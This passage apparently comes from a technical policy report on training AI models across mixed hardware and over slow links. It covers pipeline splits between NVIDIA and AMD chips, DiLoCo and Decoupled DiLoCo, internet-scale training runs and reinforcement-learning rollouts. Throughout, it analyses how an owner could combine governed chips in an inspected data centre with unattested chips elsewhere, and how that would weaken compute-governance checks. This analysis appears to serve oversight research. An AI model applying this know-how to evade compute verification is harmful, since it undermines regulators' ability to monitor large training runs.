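If four stages each need 100 milliseconds per micro-batch, with 64 micro-batches, *α* = 1 and a negligible update time, the step lasts 64 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.7 seconds. If one stage needs 130 milliseconds instead, the step lasts 64 × 0.13 + 0.3 = 8.62 seconds. The 30% delay in one stage makes the whole run take 29% longer because it recurs with every micro-batch.

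The formula has no term for sending activations from one stage to the next. Tang and colleagues' system makes most of these transfers while the chips are computing, so the transfers add little time to the step.

### Small runs with two makers

Hu and colleagues ran their NVIDIA H200 server and their AMD MI325X server as two pipeline stages. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they gave the AMD stage 15 layers and the NVIDIA stage 17. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, they gave the AMD stage 12 and the NVIDIA stage 16. They report 98.2% of the NVIDIA server's throughput for Llama and 94.4% for Qwen2.

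These percentages are probably throughput per GPU, although the paper does not label them that way. The mixed system had 16 GPUs and the NVIDIA baseline had eight, so if the percentages were total throughput, adding eight GPUs would have slowed the run. The mixed results also fall between those of the two single-maker servers, and Hu and colleagues chose their layer splits to maximise throughput per GPU. If the percentages are per GPU, the 16 GPUs had nearly twice the total throughput of the NVIDIA server, and mixed-run efficiency was about 99% for Llama and 98% for Qwen2.

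The AMD server was only about 3% slower than the NVIDIA server on Llama and 8% slower on Qwen2, so the experiment is good evidence that combining chips from different makers slows training only a little, but weak evidence about combining chips of very different speeds. Hu and colleagues warn that a poor split of layers can make the mixed system slower than the slowest server alone, as happened to Meng and colleagues.

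Wang and colleagues used HetCCL (Peking) to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA A800 servers and servers from an unnamed maker. Two servers of each kind, running together, had 56% higher throughput than the two NVIDIA servers alone and 64% higher than the other two alone. This implies that the mixed run achieved about 80% of the sum of the two pairs' separate throughputs.

Mixing makers probably accounts for only part of the missing 20%. A pair with one server of each kind took 7.6% longer per step than two NVIDIA servers. The other maker's servers were about 5% slower on their own, so at equal cluster size the efficiency was around 95%. Adding servers seems to have reduced efficiency more. When Wang and colleagues went from four mixed servers to eight, throughput rose by at most 51%, where perfect scaling would have doubled it. A uniform cluster also loses efficiency when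 it spreads a small model over more servers.

### How efficiency can exceed 100%

Tang and colleagues ran by far the largest tests. They trained a 100-billion-parameter model with 96 layers on four kinds of chip, which they identify only as A to D. For baselines, they trained the model on 256 chips of each kind separately, with a batch of 2 million tokens.

| Chip | Peak speed compared with an NVIDIA A100 | Memory | Measure needed to fit the model | Tokens per second per chip |
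|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 GB | None | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 GB | Recomputation | 143.7 |
| C | Under 0.5 times | 32 GB | Recomputation | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 GB | Moving data to host memory | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest peak speed of the four but trained more slowly than A or B because it had so little memory.

Combining A, B and C in one run of 768 chips gave a mixed-run efficiency of 109.03%. Adding D brought the total to 1,024 chips and gave 104.29%. Tang and colleagues enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of chips, to 6 million tokens in the first run and 8 million in the second. With the batch held at 2 million tokens, efficiency was 89.56% on 768 chips and 77.45% on 1,024.

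The figures above 100% arise because the baseline runs were short of memory. Tang and colleagues explain this using a run that mixes chips A and B. Alone, chip B has to fill every position in the pipeline, including the front stages, which need the most memory. It can fit the model only by recomputing activations or by splitting each layer across at least eight chips, which adds communication. In the mixed run, chip A takes the front stages and chip B the later ones, where it can turn recomputation off and split each layer across fewer chips. Chip B then works faster than it did alone, so the combined throughput exceeds the sum of the baselines. The best result was 16.37% above that sum, among configurations of up to 2,432 chips.

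Such a bonus is likely only if some of the chips are short of memory for the model. If the governed chips already have ample memory for their share of the model, their baseline has no waste to recover. The governed chips can also receive the bonus, since slow unattested chips with plenty of memory could take over the front of the pipeline and free faster governed chips from recomputation.

The constant-batch results combine the efficiency lost to mixing chips with the efficiency lost to scale. When a cluster grows but its batch does not, each pipeline gets more stages or fewer micro-batches, so the bubble takes up a larger share of each step. A uniform cluster that grew from 256 to 1,024 chips on the same batch would also lose efficiency, but Tang and colleagues' baselines stayed at 256 chips.

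The published baselines and efficiencies imply that the last group added, the 256 D chips, contributed about 89% of the throughput they would have on their own when the batch grew from 6 million to 8 million tokens, but only about 38% when it stayed at 2 million. Batches of 6 and 8 million tokens are within the normal range for large runs, so the better figures are realistic for an owner with room to enlarge the batch. Beyond some size, however, a larger batch makes training less effective per token, so an owner who had already reached that size would be closer to the lower figures.

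### Why the link mattered less than the division of work

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time, in a run on 384 A chips and 1,024 B chips.

| Change to the full system | Length of a training step |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Less overlap between transfers and computation | 101.8% |
| Simpler method of redistributing activations between stages | 104.8% |
| TCP through host memory instead of direct RDMA | 110.1% |
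| Uniform division of the layers | 126.4% |

The redistribution in the third row is needed because neighbouring stages may split their layers over different numbers of chips. If a stage with four chips per layer sends activations to a stage with two, the data has to arrive in different portions.

Dividing the layers uniformly added more than twice as much time as replacing the fast link with the slow one. A slow transfer delays the run only by the part that the chips cannot overlap with other computation, whereas an overloaded stage delays every micro-batch because everything else waits for it to finish computing.

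Memory seems a more likely cause of most of the 26.4% than raw speed, since chips A and B differed in speed by only 5% in their separate runs. A uniform plan cannot use chip A's larger memory to reduce the load on chip B.

Wang and colleagues' training runs also show that a pipeline loses relatively little speed to a slow link. Direct transfers had many times the bandwidth of Gloo, but switching to them shortened a training step by only 9.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 16.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

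The speed of the link between chips matters more when there is less computation to overlap with communication. Tang and colleagues found larger gains from direct RDMA with an eight-layer model on two servers than in the run on 1,408 chips. A run big enough to concern a regulator has far more computation per chip than the eight-layer test, so a moderately slower link between governed and unattested chips would slow training less than a careless division of the model among them. The owner can correct a careless division in software.

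### Older chips from the same maker

Mixing generations of NVIDIA GPUs avoids the problem of incompatible libraries, but the chips still differ in speed and memory. Two systems were tested on such mixes, with larger models than HetCCL (Seoul) used and slower networks than H2 used.

Some tests in *HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) combined gaming cards (the RTX 3080 Ti, 3090 and 4090) with A800 data-centre GPUs. The servers were connected by Ethernet at 5.6 gigabits a second, less than 3% of the speed of a 200-gigabit network card. Each mix was compared with a cluster of A800s that had nearly the same total peak speed and also used Ethernet. For models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, the mixed clusters averaged 0.83 times the throughput of the uniform ones and reached 1.01 times at best. This ratio differs from mixed-run efficiency, which compares a mixed cluster with the sum of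 its own parts rather than with another cluster. It suggests that an owner could replace data-centre GPUs with a mixture of weaker cards of equal total speed and lose about a sixth of the throughput. Uniform clusters with RDMA were considerably faster than both kinds of Ethernet cluster.

HexiScale adjusts how both the layers and the batch are split among GPUs. In one test, Yan and colleagues found that splitting the layers evenly reduced throughput by 11.46% and splitting the batch evenly reduced it by 9.55%. They also simulated eight GPUs of three kinds in three servers. Their best plan with identical settings for all the GPUs took 41.52 seconds per step, while the plan with unequal settings took 25.55 seconds. The faster plan used two pipelines, which finished within 7% of each other although their shares of the batch differed by 40%.

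Guo, Daudjee and colleagues (2025) tested *Zorse* on three clusters of up to 128 GPUs, with models of up to 65 billion parameters. One cluster contained 4 H100s and 16 A100s. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 but, in these versions, has only about 15% more memory, so an H100 could not hold three times as many layers. Zorse cuts each stage into smaller parts and keeps idle parts in host memory. On the 65-billion-parameter model, the cluster reached 62.88% of its theoretical peak speed, compared with 24.59% for the best competing system.

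Guo and colleagues also compared each GPU type's utilization in the mixed cluster with that in a group of only that type. Utilization was similar, even though a smaller, uniform group should have been easier to run efficiently. Zorse used Gloo for some of the traffic between groups, and this did not limit its speed.

Old chips remained poor at training large models, however well the system balanced the work among them. Guo and colleagues' largest cluster had 96 T4s, 16 V100s and 16 A10Gs, none with more than 24 GB of memory, spread over two cloud regions. It reached only 15.44% of its peak speed on a 33-billion-parameter model. The cluster of H100s and A100s, whose nominal speed was almost the same, reached 63.39% on a model of that size. An inspector who valued a stock of old chips by adding up their peak speeds would overestimate it several times over.

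### Numerical differences between makers

Chips from different makers can get slightly different answers to the same calculation. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the total, and makers choose different orders. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times.

Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four kinds of chip. At every step, they compared the model's loss, or prediction error, with the loss on an NVIDIA A100. The average relative difference was 0.391% for chip A, 0.477% for B, 0.584% for C and 1.215% for D, all under the team's limit of 1.5%. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so it does not show whether any chip learned consistently worse than the A100. Each run also used only one kind of chip, so these tests did not cover mixed training.

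Kim and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on NVIDIA GPUs alone, on AMD GPUs alone, and on both together. The final losses differed by less than 0.7%, and the loss curves nearly coincided. The loss curves of Hu and colleagues' mixed and uniform runs also overlapped closely.

The effect of rounding differences between makers' chips depends on how the training work is split. In a pipeline divided by maker, the same kind of chip always computes a given layer, so training can adapt to that chip's rounding. In data parallelism, if each chip updates its own full copy of the model, the copies could slowly drift apart when the chips round differently. The ZeRO methods that Kim and colleagues used avoid this because only one chip updates each weight and the others receive the result.

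### Engineering cost

Getting close agreement took work. Tang and colleagues built a common software layer with more than 300 standard operations, and tools that compare each operation's results across chips and detect numbers too large for the format. HetCCL (Peking) contains about 30,000 lines of code. Hu and colleagues had to debug hangs in a system of only two servers.

Much of this effort is needed only once, and later users can avoid some of it because both Yu and colleagues and Meng and colleagues have published their code. Planning the division of work already takes little computing time. Tang and colleagues' program planned the run on 1,408 chips in 12.29 seconds, and HexiScale's planner took less than seven minutes for 1,024 simulated GPUs. A capable company or state could probably manage the engineering for a large run, while a small group with a few hundred assorted chips might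 not find it worthwhile.

### Frontier scale, long runs and mixture-of-experts models

These experiments were all smaller than a frontier training run. The largest used 2,432 chips and a model of 100 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues note that leading models have grown to trillions of parameters. Efficiency on a few thousand chips is only a rough guide to efficiency on tens of thousands, because a larger cluster has more chances for one slow group to delay the others.

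The runs were also short. The checks of numerical agreement lasted 300 to 1,000 steps, and Hu and colleagues' test of stable throughput lasted 500, whereas a full run lasts weeks or months. Over that time chips overheat, slow down and fail, so a division of work that was right at the start can become wrong. HetCCL (Seoul) measures speeds only once, before training, and Kim and colleagues list repeated measurement as future work. HetCCL (Peking) has no failure handling beyond what the chip makers' own libraries provide. Small numerical differences could also accumulate over a full run without being detectable in the first 1,000 steps.

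The models in the cross-maker training tests were dense, meaning every token uses all the weights. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks. Chips that hold different experts have to exchange tokens in every such layer, which puts much more demand on the links than an ordinary pipeline does.

There is some evidence that this design can suit older chips in clusters that mix generations of NVIDIA GPUs. *HeterMoE* (2025) describes a system that runs the experts on older GPUs, which are still fairly efficient at that work. Newer GPUs handle the attention calculations, which relate tokens to one another. When V100s replaced half the GPUs in a cluster of A40s, the system kept 95% of the original throughput on average. None of the cross-maker experiments includes a comparable test, and their results for dense models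 may not apply to this design.

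## Joining separate clusters over a slow link

All the methods so far exchange gradients or activations at every training step, which is usually too slow between two buildings with an ordinary network connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an extreme case, in which computers on home internet connections train a model of 671 billion weights by plain data parallelism. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of gradients would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

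Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. Each island trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the islands combine their weights. Chips in different islands never join the same all-reduce or pipeline, so differences in maker, speed and software matter much less. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model can be worse than one the same chips trained by synchronizing at every step.

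### DiLoCo

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every island starts a round with the same weights, *θ*, and its own share of the training data. Island *m* trains for *H* steps with an ordinary optimiser, while its chips exchange gradients only with one another, and ends up with the weights *θ_m*. The *N* islands then calculate

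*Δ_m* = *θ* − *θ_m*

*Δ* = (1/*N*) × Σ *Δ_m*

*θ_new* = OuterOpt(*θ*, *Δ*)

Each island calculates the change in its weights, and the islands average these changes. A second, "outer" optimiser then updates *θ* to *θ_new*, using this average as if it were a gradient. All the islands start the next round from *θ_new*.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and reaches 0.90 in the governed island and 0.94 in the unattested one. It has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. If the outer optimiser only subtracted this average, the new weight would be 0.92, the plain average of the two islands. DiLoCo's outer optimiser instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that falls round after round falls faster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) reports that momentum gives much better models than plain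 averaging.

A difference in weights contains one number per weight, as a gradient does, so each exchange is as large as in data parallelism. But exchanges happen only once every *H* steps, which cuts average traffic by a factor of *H*. In the small example model, the islands would exchange 256 MB every 500 steps, or about 0.5 MB per step. Douillard and colleagues found that eight islands performed as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

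The islands do not need a direct connection. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant uploaded its update to ordinary cloud storage and downloaded the others' updates from there. With this arrangement, a governed chip never exchanges data with an unattested one. It trains with the other chips in its island and occasionally receives new weights from its host, much as it would when loading a saved copy of the model.

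### Sending fragments and compressing them

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because all the weights still cross the link at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lowers the peak by dividing the model into fragments and synchronising them at different times. With 24 fragments and *H* = 24, one fragment crosses at every step, so the load on the link is small and steady, though each weight still crosses only once in 24 steps.

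The islands also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and they apply the update *τ* steps later. A short delay has little effect on the model. Streaming DiLoCo's third saving is to send each number in 4 bits instead of the 16 or 32 common in training.

In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, compressing values from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Lidin and colleagues still used 2 bits successfully. In every block of 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This is 146 times less data than sending every value in 32 bits. Each participant added part of what it had left out to its next update, so most of that information arrived late instead of being lost.

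### Learners that do not wait for one another

In both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, a fast island has to wait for a slow one at every exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. It calls each island a learner and adds a central synchroniser, a program on ordinary CPUs that keeps the shared copy of the weights. The learners train continuously and report their progress after every step. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser collects it from the learners that have reported, merges the versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result back. Each learner overwrites its version when the new one arrives.

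The synchroniser waits only for a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, *K*. If *K* equals the total number of learners, the slowest one holds up the rest. If *K* is 1, the synchroniser can proceed after a single report, but it may then leave out most of the learners. It therefore also has a grace window, during which it waits for latecomers as long as this does not delay training. The time available is

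slack = *τ* × *t_step* − (*t_quorum* + *t_sync*)

where *t_step* is the length of a training step, *t_quorum* is the time to reach the quorum, and *t_sync* is the time to synchronise the fragment. With one-second steps, *τ* = 2, and 0.6 seconds each for the quorum and the synchronisation, the slack is 0.8 seconds. The grace window uses only part of it, to leave a safety margin.

Because fast learners process more text between exchanges, the synchroniser gives each learner the weight

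*w* = tokens × (tokens / steps)

counted since the learner last received that fragment. The first factor rewards the amount of text, and the second rewards larger batches, which give less noisy updates. An island that takes as many steps as another but uses batches half the size gets a quarter of the weight, even though it processed half as much text. The formula therefore discounts small islands more heavily than their share of the computation would suggest.

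A broken learner does not stop the others, which matters if the unattested chips are old or unreliable. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps, was 58% for a data-parallel system that could drop failed groups of chips and continue, and 88% for eight decoupled learners.

### Google's measurements of bandwidth and quality

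Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports the best-known bandwidth figures for the method. Training across eight data centres needs 0.84 gigabits a second with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 198 with data parallelism. Both figures come from simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second training steps, and give the bandwidth needed for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing.

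The bandwidth saving is about 236-fold. Sending each weight only once every 24 steps accounts for a factor of 24, and compressing 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4. The rest probably comes mostly from giving each transfer two full steps to finish. Without compression, the requirement is 3.3 gigabits a second. It grows in proportion to the size of the model and falls as steps get longer. With compression and five-second steps, it is 0.17 gigabits a second, compared with 40 for data parallelism. A bandwidth cap that made ordinary data parallelism impractical could leave this kind of training almost unaffected.

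Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It used eight learners, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. They trained about as fast as eight learners in a single data centre. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over the same distances. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning to use data parallelism between regions would have arranged more bandwidth.

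Douillard reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data parallelism. These averages are probably for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, since the detailed scores for that model give nearly the same numbers.

Another experiment tested islands that are available only some of the time. Training started with four learners, and others joined intermittently and were present for half of the run's total computation. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut the training time by 25%, and quadrupling it cut the time by 38%, as expected if the added learners cause no delay. Benchmark scores barely changed. Data parallelism gained nothing from a doubling, because it had to send the added learners a copy of the model before continuing and then exchange gradients with them over slow links.

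### Two generations of TPU in one run

The same team tested mixed hardware by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with eight learners, four on Google's v5p TPUs and four on another TPU generation. The other generation is the v5e in the paper's text but the v6e in the caption of the results table. The v6e seems more likely, because Douillard's announcement also uses the v6e and v5p as its example of mixed generations.

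The team varied the number of chips per learner to allow for differences in memory. The slowest learner was then 18% slower than the fastest, and the team artificially added another 10% of variation in speed.

| | Quorum of 8 | Quorum of 1, no grace window | Quorum of 1 with grace window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Average score, text benchmarks | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Average score, vision benchmarks | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

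With a quorum of eight, the faster learners spent part of their time idle. A quorum of one kept them busy but lowered the model's quality, because the synchroniser usually merged only one learner's work at a time. Adding the grace window restored the quality without reducing goodput.

The small differences between the first and last columns mean little. One text benchmark, BoolQ, accounts for almost all of the apparent gain in text. A data-parallel run with the same model size and number of tokens averaged 55.1 on text and 38.2 on vision.

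The test is good evidence that two chip generations can share a run without waiting for each other. It is weaker evidence for islands with very different speeds, because the team had already made the learners similar in speed. The NVIDIA and AMD chips in the HetCCL (Seoul) tests, by contrast, differed by a factor of two.

### Islands from different makers

Both TPU generations come from Google, and no published low-communication run seems to have combined chips from different makers. Hu and colleagues trained on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs together, but the GPUs were connected by fast, direct links and exchanged data at every step.

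Prime, an open-source framework based on DiLoCo, has been run separately on NVIDIA and AMD chips. Its developers used it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on NVIDIA H100s. Basit and Jassani (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Walkthrough of Decentralized LLM Training on AMD GPUs*, used it on AMD's MI300 to train a 150-million-parameter model in two groups that exchanged weights every 500 steps. The model's loss was lower than with ordinary training, but both groups were on one machine, so the test did not involve a slow link.

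Combining an NVIDIA island with an AMD island should be easier than the mixed training runs researchers have already completed. Each island can use its own maker's library, and only weights in a standard number format need to pass between them. Rounding differences also have less chance to build up, because every island regularly replaces its weights with the shared ones. No one has published a test of this, so there is some doubt about quality over a long run, but much less about whether the data exchange would work.

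### Quality falls as islands multiply

Splitting the same chips into many islands usually produces a worse model than splitting them into a few. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with up to 96 copies of the model, one per island. The total batch and the number of training tokens stayed fixed, and the copies exchanged weights every 30 steps. The table shows the final loss (lower is better) of a 512-million-parameter model for each of four optimisers used inside the islands.

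| Optimiser inside each island | Data parallelism | 8 islands | 96 islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.958 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.787 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.676 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.663 |

With AdamW, the optimiser in the original DiLoCo, splitting the run into 96 islands raised the loss by 12%. This made the loss higher than the 2.880 reached by a model of 178 million parameters trained by data parallelism with about an eighth of the computation.

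The newer optimisers recover much of the loss. With 96 islands, SPlus finished only 2.1% above its own data-parallel result, though 3.9% above SOAP's data-parallel result, which was the best in the table. Better ways of merging the islands' updates also help. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), one such method cut the penalty for 128 islands from 16.5% to 9.7% on a 178-million-parameter model.

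The long gap between exchanges explains little of the damage. Belilovsky and colleagues also had 64 islands average their weights after every step. With AdamW, the 178-million-parameter model still finished 9.6% above data parallelism, compared with 11.4% when the islands exchanged weights every 30 steps. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different outer optimisers, but part of the problem arises within a single step. When a fixed batch is split among more islands, each island gets a smaller share and computes a noisier gradient. Its optimiser then rescales that gradient before the islands average their results, whereas data parallelism averages the gradients first and rescales once.

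An owner with one governed and one unattested cluster needs only two islands, and the penalty is far smaller with two than with many. In *LACCO* (2026), DiLoCo's loss on a 134-million-parameter model was 2.941 with two islands, 2.961 with four and 3.143 with 16. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports strong results with two or four islands, but eight islands did not match data parallelism in shorter runs.

Epoch AI converts the penalty into training compute, using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). A run with eight islands needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a run with one to reach the same quality. Extending the trend naively gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 islands. By the same trend, two islands would need about 15% more compute than one.

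This estimate is compatible with Google's finding that eight learners matched data parallelism. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, training a 2-billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens raised its average text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, a 1.5-fold difference in compute would change the score by only about one point. Scores varied by roughly that much between similar runs, so benchmark averages could easily hide the difference.

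Larger models seem to lose less. Belilovsky and colleagues found a smaller penalty at 512 million parameters than at 178 million for every optimiser they compared at both sizes. Google's decoupled learners were slightly behind data parallelism after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. However, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters more than one with 160 million. A larger model may therefore tolerate more islands but not longer gaps between exchanges.

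Results also vary between teams. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found that a version of DiLoCo performed worse than data parallelism and that later fine-tuning did not close the gap.

### Fitting the model into an island

Each DiLoCo island needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, its gradients and its optimiser data. The chips inside an island can divide that copy among themselves. Lidin and colleagues, for example, spread a 72-billion-parameter model over eight NVIDIA B200s at each participant. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides the model within each group of chips, and sends only the fastest-changing parts of the gradients between groups.

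The 3,000 unattested chips in the second building could easily meet this requirement. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training takes four to ten times the memory of the model itself, so a model with 1 trillion weights at two bytes each would need 8 to 20 TB, or 100 to 250 chips with 80 GB each. Someone with a few chips in each of many places would find the requirement much harder to meet.

One way around this is to use mixture-of-experts models, so that no machine has to update all the weights. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) used this method to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate GPUs with 48 GB each, and tested models of up to 9 billion parameters.

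*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) instead ran a pipeline over the internet. It split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, and no contributor held more than one. Compression reduced the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Contributors with the same stage kept their weights close by averaging a small fraction of them in the background. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributor machines, most with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised H100 cluster, and the final model was only slightly worse than one trained centrally. In smaller tests, training tolerated up to tenfold differences between machines.

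### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B was the largest pretraining run over the internet when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. A later run by Avraham and colleagues was much smaller.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | How participants combined their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | DiLoCo, with an 8-bit exchange every 100 steps |
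| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Compressed exchange at every step |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Heavily compressed exchange every 30 steps |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Pipeline stages on separate machines |

Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s, contributed to each round of training Covenant-72B. They trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a smaller model, each exchange took 8.3 minutes, and its GPUs were computing 82.1% of the time.

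Lidin and colleagues say each participant was limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These limits are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At the compression they describe, a participant would have to download about 37 GB from the other 19, which would take ten minutes at that download speed. The limits may have applied to each GPU, in which case the run needed several gigabits a second per participant.

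Covenant-72B scored about as well as models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it got 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The models had different training data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the slow links, but they do show that a model of this size trained over such links can be competitive.

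Training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computation needed to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used roughly 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier internet runs. The computation used in internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Even if both trends continued, internet runs would take five and a half years to catch up.

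Epoch AI expects the main obstacle to be collecting enough chips, with bandwidth a lesser problem. That obstacle affects volunteers and small companies, but not an owner who already has thousands of chips in two buildings. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate these cases into distributed training, where one organisation coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, where many parties contribute with no central coordinator. They note that developers had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though the distances are not public. They also stress that low-communication methods change how a developer can use computing power but don't reduce how much a model needs.

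It is still unknown whether DiLoCo-style training works as well at the frontier. Google has published comparisons with data parallelism only up to 9 billion parameters, and its 12-billion-parameter run tested speed. Leading developers have not had much reason to try it over slow links, because they can build large sites or pay for fast connections between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that they will build multi-gigawatt sites before spreading runs over many locations. An owner whose extra chips must stay outside the inspected data centre would have a stronger reason to accept some loss of quality.

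## Using unattested chips to generate reinforcement learning data

In low-communication training, every island still has to train a copy of the model. Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning and tool use, includes a lot of work that involves no training. The model first has to attempt many tasks, and the chips that produce these attempts only run the model, as they would for a customer.

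### Generating and updating

In a survey of the field, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop:

1. The model makes several attempts at each task in a batch. Engineers call these attempts rollouts.
2. A checker scores each rollout, for example by comparing its answer with the known one or by running tests on its code.
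3. The training chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The training chips send the new weights to the generating chips, and the loop starts again.

A common method, GRPO, compares each rollout with the others for the same task. It calculates an advantage

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r* is the rollout's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a maths problem are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

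Updating the weights requires the usual forward and backward passes, with collectives among the training chips. Generating rollouts is inference, so the chips run the model without changing it. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 106 billion weights. The rollouts came from eight-GPU servers that did not synchronise with one another, and their total output grew in proportion to their number. A program on ordinary CPUs gave out tasks, collected the rollouts and passed them to the training chips.

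A generating server may still split the model across its chips and use collectives to run it, but the training chips take no part in those collectives.

### Traffic for a 100-billion-parameter model

The table applies settings from INTELLECT-3 to a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. INTELLECT-3 is close enough to that size for the settings to be realistic. Each step used 256 tasks with 16 rollouts each, every rollout could contain up to 65,536 tokens, and a step took about 1,500 seconds. The table assumes that every rollout reaches the maximum length.

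| Data | Direction | Size per step | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the weights | To generating chips | 200 GB | 1.1 gigabits a second |
| Only the weights that changed | To generating chips | about 2 GB | 11 megabits a second |
| Rollout tokens, 4 bytes each | To training chips | 1.1 GB | 6 megabits a second |
| Probability of each token, 4 bytes each | To training chips | 1.1 GB | 6 megabits a second |

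Scores add almost no data, since there is only one per rollout. If the training chips send full copies of the weights, they send about 100 times as much data as they receive. Each building needs only one copy, because the servers there can pass it on. This exchange happens once every 25 minutes, whereas data-parallel pretraining would exchange 200 GB of gradients at every step, which often lasts only seconds.

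The second row relies on a side effect of rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights do not change between steps in BF16, the 16-bit format the model runs in. BF16 cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, but a typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by only about 0.000003. The training chips keep a more precise copy in which small changes accumulate, so a weight changes in BF16 only after many steps in the same direction.

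Sending only the changed weights and their positions cut the update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the generating chips could still reconstruct the full weights exactly. At the same ratio, the update for a 100-billion-parameter model would be about 2 GB, roughly the size of the returned rollouts. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a lossless reduction of about 100-fold.

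Some developers train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. Most of an adapter's values change at each update, so sending only the changed ones saves little data. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes a system that instead compresses a 139.5 MB adapter update to 2.3 MB and works well on a 62.5 megabit-per-second link.

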